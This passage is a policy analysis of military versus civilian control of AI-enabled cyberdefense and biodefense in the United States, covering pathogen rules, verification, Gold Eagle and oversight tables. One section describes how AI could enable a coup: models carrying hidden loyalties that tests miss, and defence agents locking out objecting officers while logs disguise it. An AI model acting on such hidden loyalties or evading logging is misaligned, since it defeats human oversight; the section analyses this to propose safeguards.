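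The table applies the policy and the treaty to the 2001 projects and their AI equivalents. The entries are interpretations of the two texts, not official rulings.

| Work | July 2026 US policy | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Making a strain that may defeat a vaccine, to test the vaccine | Banned or subject to review, depending on the likely result and harm | Allowed in small quantities for a protective purpose |
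| Building a germ factory and running it with harmless germs | Probably not covered | Probably allowed if the purpose is protective |
| Building part of a germ bomb | Probably not covered | Disputed |
| Predicting by computer which changes would defeat a vaccine | Allowed unless a listed foreign party is involved | Not mentioned, so purpose decides |
| Making an agent that a computer designed | Same rules as any other laboratory work | Purpose and quantity decide |

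The policy is strictest about work that could make people ill and contains little about the projects that look most like preparations for war. That makes sense for a safety rule, but it means that complying with the policy does little to reassure a foreign government.

Leaving computer work unrestricted is defensible, since a ban would hinder vaccine research and be very hard to enforce. But most of the checking then has to happen when a design is made into a physical sample. Since 13 October 2026, companies that sell DNA have been expected under a federal standard to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences resemble nothing on a government list. At the start of that month, the government had not issued the promised guidance on how to do this, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). Giordano (2026), in *The Recent Rash of Biotechnology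 Risks*, wants the Pentagon to require standard screening across the work it funds. Screening by suppliers would miss DNA that a military laboratory makes itself, so the laboratory would need to run the same check in-house.

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Agencies had until mid-November to explain how they will apply the policy, but the Pentagon appears not to have published any guidance by early December. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous experiments stays in force until agencies issue their guidance and the review system is running.

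### What could an outsider check?

The Army says that its October 2026 biodefense strategy has no offensive side. Anyone can check this by reading the strategy, but they would learn little about work outside the Army. The 2001 projects belonged to the CIA and to Pentagon offices outside the Army, so the Army could have truthfully made the same claim about its own strategy that year.

Evidence of a weapons programme is most useful when defensive programmes rarely produce it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% suspicion that a country has a secret weapons programme. If every weapons programme has secure laboratories and so do 90% of defensive ones, finding such a laboratory raises the suspicion only to about 5.5%. If half of weapons programmes train troops to attack with germs, and only one defensive programme in 200 does anything that looks like it, finding such training raises the suspicion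 to 84%. Large production plants and delivery systems are similarly revealing, and satellites or defectors may expose them. Neither appears in the published US budget or the public annual US report, though a secret programme would not appear there.

Visits can reveal more, but the choice of sites matters. British and American experts who toured several Biopreparat institutes in 1991 left convinced that they had seen weapons work, despite their hosts' denials. After Cuba's president declared its institutes open in 2002, a private American group visited nine facilities, but Leitenberg found that only five were among the 11 relevant institutes Cuba had listed in its treaty documents.

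France and Germany have let foreign experts visit some of their biodefense laboratories to try out this kind of openness. According to CBW Events (2025), some governments consider such voluntary measures a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas for it. The United States could arrange similar visits at USAMRIID without waiting for the talks in Geneva. CDC inspectors already have access there and can stop the Army's work, as the 2019 shutdown showed, but they check safety and security, not whether the work's purpose is defensive.

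Visitors to a laboratory could not see threat studies done only on computers. The Army could keep a complete log of these studies and publish a digital fingerprint of it every month, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log but reveals nothing about its contents. Cleared reviewers from Congress or another agency could later read the log, confirm that nobody had rewritten it and compare it with the laboratory's DNA orders. They could also publish how many computer studies had led to experiments. The fingerprint cannot show that staff logged every study, so the reviewers would also need the data centre's own records of who used its computers.

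## Which parts of this work should the military run?

Armed forces have to protect their own networks and treat their own troops. The dispute is over whether they should also do work outside the military, such as securing hospital computers, finding flaws in commercial software and tracking civilian outbreaks. Under the text of Executive Order 14409 published by the White House, the defence secretary is responsible for defending the Pentagon's systems, an interagency committee for defending national-security systems such as classified networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for defending the government's civilian systems. Most companies, hospitals and local utilities have to defend themselves, with whatever help they can get.

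### The case for military control

The most practical argument for using the military is its capacity. The Pentagon has about 240,000 cyber workers, although many do routine computer support. CISA had 3,732 positions before the Trump administration proposed cutting 1,083 of them, and it lost more than a third of its staff by the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026). The administration is now trying to rebuild the agency, which has dropped its hiring limits, added about 200 people and expects at least 400 more. But Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in June that hiring 600 people could take a year, so CISA may be short of staff for much of 2027.

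Armed forces also have guarded laboratories, classified computers and staff with security clearances. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that the government has to search for AI-enabled threats itself, and on a large scale, because no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover. Such a search could produce findings too sensitive for an ordinary office network. It therefore needs a secure site, but a civilian department can run one. Los Alamos, where Generous and Cook work, belongs to the Department of Energy.

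The military's global reach and intelligence are harder to replace. The US military has medical laboratories in countries such as Kenya, Thailand and Peru, where its scientists may encounter a disease long before it reaches an American hospital. Its intelligence agencies may know things that a civilian doctor or network manager has no way to find out, such as which toxin an enemy has been making or which foreign group is preparing to attack a port.

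Commanders can also act quickly, for example by ordering every unit to install a patch tonight or by keeping a battalion in its barracks. Civilian officials have some of the same power. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, which now have to fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. But neither CISA nor a general can order a water company to install a patch, so the military's advantage in speed is mostly limited to its own organisation.

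### The case against it

A flaw in common software mostly exposes civilian organisations. If people in a classified programme find it, somebody has to approve disclosing it before anyone outside can fix it. Security review can delay outbreak data in the same way. If a surveillance system detects an outbreak in a barracks nine days early, a nine-day review would cancel that advantage for the town next to the base.

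Foreign partners may also refuse to work with soldiers. In 2008 Indonesia's health minister told hospitals to stop sending samples to a US Navy laboratory in Jakarta, partly because she suspected the Americans' motives, and the laboratory later closed. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to disparage China's COVID-19 vaccine to people in the Philippines. Anyone who learned of that campaign would have good reason to doubt health advice from the US military. Allies do invite Cyber Command's teams to search their networks, but the host government decides what the teams may see.

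Civilian agencies may lose money if the military takes over their work. Cost-cutting caused CISA's recent losses, and there is no sign its funds went to Cyber Command. Still, if Cyber Command filled the gap, Congress would have less reason to restore the civilian agency. The same could happen in health. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that the cornerstone of defence against AI-enabled biological threats is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. That ability depends on hospitals, health departments and vaccine factories. The first recommendation in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* is to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also civilian.

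The arguments for and against military control mostly concern different tasks. The arguments for it are strong when the work involves the military's own networks, patients it employs or secret information it holds. For other work, the military can still help civilian agencies that ask.

### What the law allows at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress permits it. An Army team can help a hospital repair its servers after a civilian agency requests support, but it generally cannot search a suspect's computer for evidence. The act does not apply to National Guard units while a governor commands them. Congress has also made exceptions, including the Insurrection Act and a law that lets the attorney general request military help in an emergency involving a biological or chemical weapon.

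Military defenders generally need the owner's permission to enter a private network. Getting it during an attack would delay their response, so a power company that supplies a base could sign an agreement in advance. The agreement should state which systems the defenders may enter, what data they may copy and when they must leave.

A privacy rule based on HIPAA, a 1996 law, separately protects health records. A clinic may tell a commander about a soldier's condition without the soldier's consent if the commander needs the information for the mission. This exception does not cover the soldier's spouse or children, even if they attend the same clinic. Clinics may also give data to public health authorities legally authorized to collect it, and much outbreak surveillance works this way.

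Removing names from records gives limited protection. Suppose a base has 3,000 residents, and each record shows the person's sex, year of birth and building. Two sexes, 25 birth years and 30 buildings make 1,500 possible combinations, or an average of two people for each. When two people fit a record, a commander who knows that one of them was away that week can identify the other. A surveillance system should therefore send commanders totals for each building and leave individual records with the doctors.

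### Could someone use defensive AI to seize power?

Another objection applies to civilian agencies as well as armed forces. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that control of advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power. In the past, people who attempted this needed many soldiers to obey them and many officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse or warn others. AI that does their jobs would remove that check.

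This could happen in several ways. A head of state could command AI systems that always obey the person in charge. Someone who helps train a model could give it a hidden loyalty that tests do not reveal, and the model could pass this on to the systems it helps build. A few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use the models' skill at planning, weapons design and hacking against everyone else.

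The full argument concerns AI that can replace most soldiers and officials, which today's agents cannot do. But somebody could misuse network-defence agents well before AI reaches that point. If agents can disable any account on an army's networks, whoever controls them could lock out officers who object to an illegal order, read their messages and cut off a base whose commander refuses to cooperate. All this might appear in the logs as a response to an intrusion.

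The more people an illegal order needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or report it. For a rough estimate, suppose each person who receives the order has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. If the order needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI agents do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is about 90%. People influence each other, so a real group might be more obedient or more rebellious than this, but replacing 990 of them with AI agents still removes most of the opportunities for someone to object.

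Health surveillance is less useful to a plotter. It can show where people are and whom they have met. A false outbreak alert could also confine a loyal unit to its barracks, but doctors would soon notice that nobody was ill.

Defensive software cannot occupy a parliament, and officers who lose their accounts can still use telephones, but plotters may need only a few hours of confusion. A stronger objection to the argument is that hundreds of organisations share responsibility for US military networks, so nobody could easily control them all. GAO found that this fragmentation also wastes money. A single system of agents for every network would save some of that money, but it would remove the protection that fragmentation provides.

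Supporters of automation can also point out that a foreign hacker with a stolen administrator password could do much of the same damage. This is a good reason to limit what any single account can do, whether a person or an agent uses it.

Moving the work to a civilian agency would not solve the problem, because the same president appoints the heads of civilian and military agencies. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also chairs the administration's AI body, the SI Force. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that in November he also became acting national cyber director, while the Senate considers Kirsten Davies for the post. There is no sign that Clayton has misused these posts. But the NSA has to consult the national cyber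 director on which AI models count as dangerous, and this is a weaker check when one person holds several of the relevant jobs.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see a similar trade-off in a much larger project, a US government race to build the most advanced AI itself. They think central control would make safeguards easier to apply and keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but they rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as high. A defensive programme can keep some of the benefits of central control if the services share tests and standards while each stays in charge of its own agents.

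The most useful safeguard is probably to require two people from different organisations to approve any action that locks out many users at once. An inspector outside the chain of command should receive a copy of the logs immediately. Neither measure would slow the ten-minute blocks that agents most need to make on their own.

### Gold Eagle puts the Treasury in charge

Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July 2026, with help from the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) announced the launch of the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses Gold Eagle and the Pentagon provides support.

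Gold Eagle is supposed to stop several organisations from scanning the same code and reporting the same flaw. A senior official said that engineers from industry and government would confirm, rank and fix the flaws (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026). The White House would not say which companies were taking part. SC Media reports that participation is voluntary and that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

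In August CISA and the Treasury launched the software that takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements become cases in CISA's existing disclosure system, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). By late October the platform was being prepared for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting them first, CISA's Jay Gazlay said in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He added that most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored, and that he wants proof of a flaw's effects before telling anybody to act.

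If 200,000 reports arrive in a year and an engineer spends an hour on each, checking them all would occupy about 100 engineers full time. If AI sorts the reports first and dismisses 95% of them, about five engineers can check the rest. But if 1,000 of the reports describe serious flaws and the AI wrongly dismisses 2% of those, 20 serious flaws will go unread. Engineers should therefore also check a random sample of the dismissed reports.

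Gold Eagle has begun to take in reports, but the government does not seem to have published how many flaws it has helped to fix. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the promises were overblown but expected some help with deciding what to patch first. Companies may also hesitate to share information about flaws, because at launch the main legal protections for doing so ran only until 30 September 2026 (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*).

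A large collection of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. In November FinCEN, a Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime, disconnected some of its systems after a cyber incident (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). Nothing suggests that the incident affected Gold Eagle, but it shows that such data would not automatically be safe on a civilian department's systems. The military could guard the data while the Treasury and CISA decide what to do with it. The NSA may want to use a flaw itself, so it should not be able to delay a report to the software maker.

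### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines, gave the military a larger role. The health department and the Pentagon launched it in May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna ran supply and distribution. Army contracting staff arranged purchases, and military planners helped factories get scarce equipment. The FDA, outside the operation, judged whether the vaccines were safe and effective.

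Two vaccines had emergency authorisation by 18 December, seven months after the launch. Much of the speed came from paying companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished, so that doses would be ready if the vaccine worked. It is hard to tell how much the military added. Pfizer, for example, accepted a large advance order but no government money for development. The Pentagon's buyers and planners probably saved the health department from having to build a similar staff during a pandemic.

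Operation Warp Speed did worse when it handed the vaccines over to state health departments and pharmacies. They gave most of the injections, often with too few staff and little notice of how many doses to expect. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. The government also signed more than $6 billion of contracts through a private intermediary, which kept many of the terms from the public.

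Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme, is a good model for producing an AI-designed drug in an emergency. The military would buy and transport the doses, civilian scientists would choose the candidates, and an independent regulator would judge them. The Pentagon's support for Warp Speed ended in December 2021, and the health department took over. A similar agreement for AI biodefense should state at the start the date or condition for ending military support, and should provide funding to local clinics before the first doses arrive.

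### The British arrangement

Britain keeps much of this work outside its defence ministry. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises companies and the public, belongs to GCHQ, a civilian intelligence agency. The armed forces defend their own networks, and a joint military and intelligence unit, the National Cyber Force, carries out operations against foreign ones. In health, the UK Health Security Agency tracks outbreaks, while the defence ministry's laboratory at Porton Down studies chemical and biological weapons.

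The response to the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury shows how civilian and military bodies can divide this work, although the attack was chemical. Civilians were in charge, and each organisation did the job it was equipped for. Porton Down identified the nerve agent, the police ran the investigation, health officials advised residents, and troops helped to clean up.

The British system has some of the same weaknesses as the American one. GCHQ is civilian, but it has the same conflict of interest over software flaws as the NSA. Access to AI is also uneven. Moulange warns in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that the scientists doing the most relevant defensive work may have the worst access to new models, partly because government computer systems are slow to change. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab may help, but it has no record to judge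 yet.

### How many of RAND's nine measures could a military carry out?

*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons, layered so that an attacker who gets past one should run into another. The right-hand column of this table is a judgment about the military's role.

| What the measures do | Number | Who mainly has to act | What a military can do |
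|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | AI companies and scientists who publish tools or data | Protect its own models and data |
| Screen the products and customers of biological suppliers | 1 | Companies that sell DNA and other materials | Screen its own purchases and laboratories |
| Detect misuse by monitoring AI models and sharing warnings | 2 | AI companies, civilian agencies and foreign governments | Contribute intelligence |
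| Provide early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | 3 | Health and intelligence agencies, drug makers and armed forces | Do much of the work for its own troops and some of it for civilians |

Six of the nine measures are therefore mostly outside a military's reach. In a hypothetical case where each measure independently stopped 30% of attempts, about 4% would get past all nine, but 34% would get past a purely military strategy that used only the three in the last row. Real measures overlap and differ in strength. Outbreak response both deters attacks and limits the damage if one happens.

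The right measure depends on the attacker. RAND expects restrictions on materials and information to stop some individuals, but states can usually get around them and may respond more to the risk of being caught. Military intelligence is more useful against a state, while a DNA supplier is better placed to notice a suspicious order from an individual. One person might also ask several AI models for help and buy from several suppliers, so that no company sees enough to become suspicious. Detecting that pattern requires a shared warning system that no single organisation can provide, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*.

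RAND's list has a narrower purpose than military biodefense. It concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, as lead author Steph Guerra discusses in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). An anthrax attack on an airbase would be a serious military problem but much smaller than that, since anthrax does not normally spread between people. A military's own detectors, medicines and protective suits matter far more against such an attack than the table suggests.

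### Proposals for defensive acceleration

Some researchers want governments to develop protective technology faster than harmful technology, a strategy called defensive acceleration. This is hard in biology because attackers have most of the natural advantages. A pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccine does not, and making one vial of a pathogen costs much less than making a billion doses of vaccine. Moulange therefore thinks neutral tools are not enough. Protein-design software helps vaccine makers and attackers about equally, whereas tools that trace an engineered pathogen to its source mainly help defenders.

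Moulange also argues that developers should do more than release a tool. They should ask defenders whether they want it, give them early versions and measure whether it improves their work. They could measure this with a randomised trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices, but with expert biodefenders instead. This proposal is especially useful because almost nobody has published such a test.

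Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive acceleration can succeed, since biological weapons seem much easier to build than to defend against. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on that strategy alone, but detecting outbreaks earlier would help even if attackers keep their advantage.

Kertai and Castro (April 2026) make similar proposals for cyberdefense in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*. They call for AI companies and agencies to test models together against realistic attacks and share information about new threats. They also propose $500 million in matching credits for using AI to find and reduce weaknesses in critical or widely used systems, which is more than three times Cyber Command's AI request for fiscal 2027. The credits would help civilians protect themselves without putting the military in charge.

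### What a dedicated programme would need

The two tables set out a programme for each field. "In place" means a US programme already has the main part of an item, and "partly" means a US programme has some of it. "Proposal" means the item has only been suggested, in some cases for the first time here.

**Cyberdefense**

| Item | What the programme needs | Status in the United States |
|---|---|---|
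| Mandate | Protect military networks, weapons software and the suppliers who maintain them, and help civilians on request | Partly: Cyber Command's AI mandate covers both defence and attack |
| Budget | A published budget line for defence alone | Partly: the $138 million request combines defence and attack |
| Staff | Specialists who stay in their jobs, including engineers who can review AI-written patches | Partly: reforms have begun, but 24,000 cyber posts are empty |
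| Computing | Secure machines that can run models from two suppliers and an open-weight fallback | Partly: a joint task force is bringing commercial models onto top-secret networks |
| Data | Common formats for network records, with a deadline for deleting personal data | Partly: the fiscal 2026 request included money for common formats |
| Testing | Regular staged attacks, with published detection and false-alarm rates | Partly: red teams and pilots exist, but the important rates are not public |
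| Separation from offence | Its own manager, and no right for attack units to take its findings | Proposal |
| Disclosure | Automatic reporting of flaws in common software, with a patch where possible, and yearly totals of flaws reported and kept | Partly: a review process exists, but the number kept is secret |
| Outside oversight | An inspector with direct access to the agents' logs, and approval from two organisations for mass lockouts | Partly: Congress and GAO review programmes, but the specific checks are proposals |
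| Measures of success | Time to detect intruders, time to install patches, and harm from wrong automatic actions | Proposal |
| Conditions for stopping | Suspend an agent that enters an unauthorised system, and close the programme if it does no better than older tools | Partly: Project Griffin requires a kill switch, but closing the programme is a proposal |

**Biodefense**

| Item | What the programme needs | Status in the United States |
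|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Protect troops, concentrating on field tests and threats that companies neglect, and support civilian agencies on request | In place, though the law does not mention AI |
| Budget | One account that shows the cost of each AI project | Partly: the account exists, but the AI costs are not visible |
| Staff | Doctors, biologists and people who maintain the software after delivery | Partly: the experts exist, but responsibility for maintenance is unclear |
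| Computing | A guaranteed share of secure government computers | Proposal: it depends partly on money for the AI Arsenal |
| Data | Troops' records under doctors' control, and civilian data as totals | Partly: a biosurveillance platform is in development |
| Testing | Unlabelled samples, simulated outbreaks and randomised trials with expert users | Partly: drills exist, but the trials are a proposal |
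| Separation from offence | No weapons work, and outside approval before anyone makes a threat that a computer designed | Partly: the treaty and US policy restrict the work, but approval depends on the likely result |
| Disclosure | Outbreak warnings to civilian health agencies within a day, and a yearly public summary of threat studies | Partly: data sharing and treaty declarations exist, but the deadline and the summary are proposals |
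| Outside oversight | Civilian safety inspectors, and cleared reviewers who can read records of computer studies | Partly: the CDC inspects laboratories for safety |
| Measures of success | Days of warning gained, false alarms, time to identify a sample, and the share of drug candidates that pass trials | Proposal |
| Conditions for stopping | Halt unsafe work at once, and end AI projects that do not improve on the usual method | Partly: the CDC can stop laboratory work, but ending AI projects is a proposal |

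The most important gap in cyberdefense is the lack of separation from offence. A separate budget would not be enough if the same commander could still move the engineers or take their exploits. The manager of the defensive programme should therefore have the right to report a flaw to the product's maker unless the government's review board decides otherwise. This would slow some intelligence operations, but it would make the programme easier for allies and software companies to trust.

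The conditions for stopping a programme should require enough tests for a fair decision. Suppose an older detector catches 60 of 100 staged attacks and an AI detector catches 64 of another 100. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, so it would be a poor reason either to continue or to stop. If each detector faced 2,000 attacks and the rates stayed the same, the AI's advantage would probably be real. Automated red teams can run that many tests on a network, but nobody can run thousands of drug trials, so a biodefense programme would have to set longer deadlines and accept more uncertainty.

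Somebody outside the programme should make the final decision on whether a project continues, because managers rarely recommend closing their own projects. The Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons could judge the results and report them to Congress. If a project ends, its staff should hand over the data, the test results and details of any unreported flaws so that another agency can use them.
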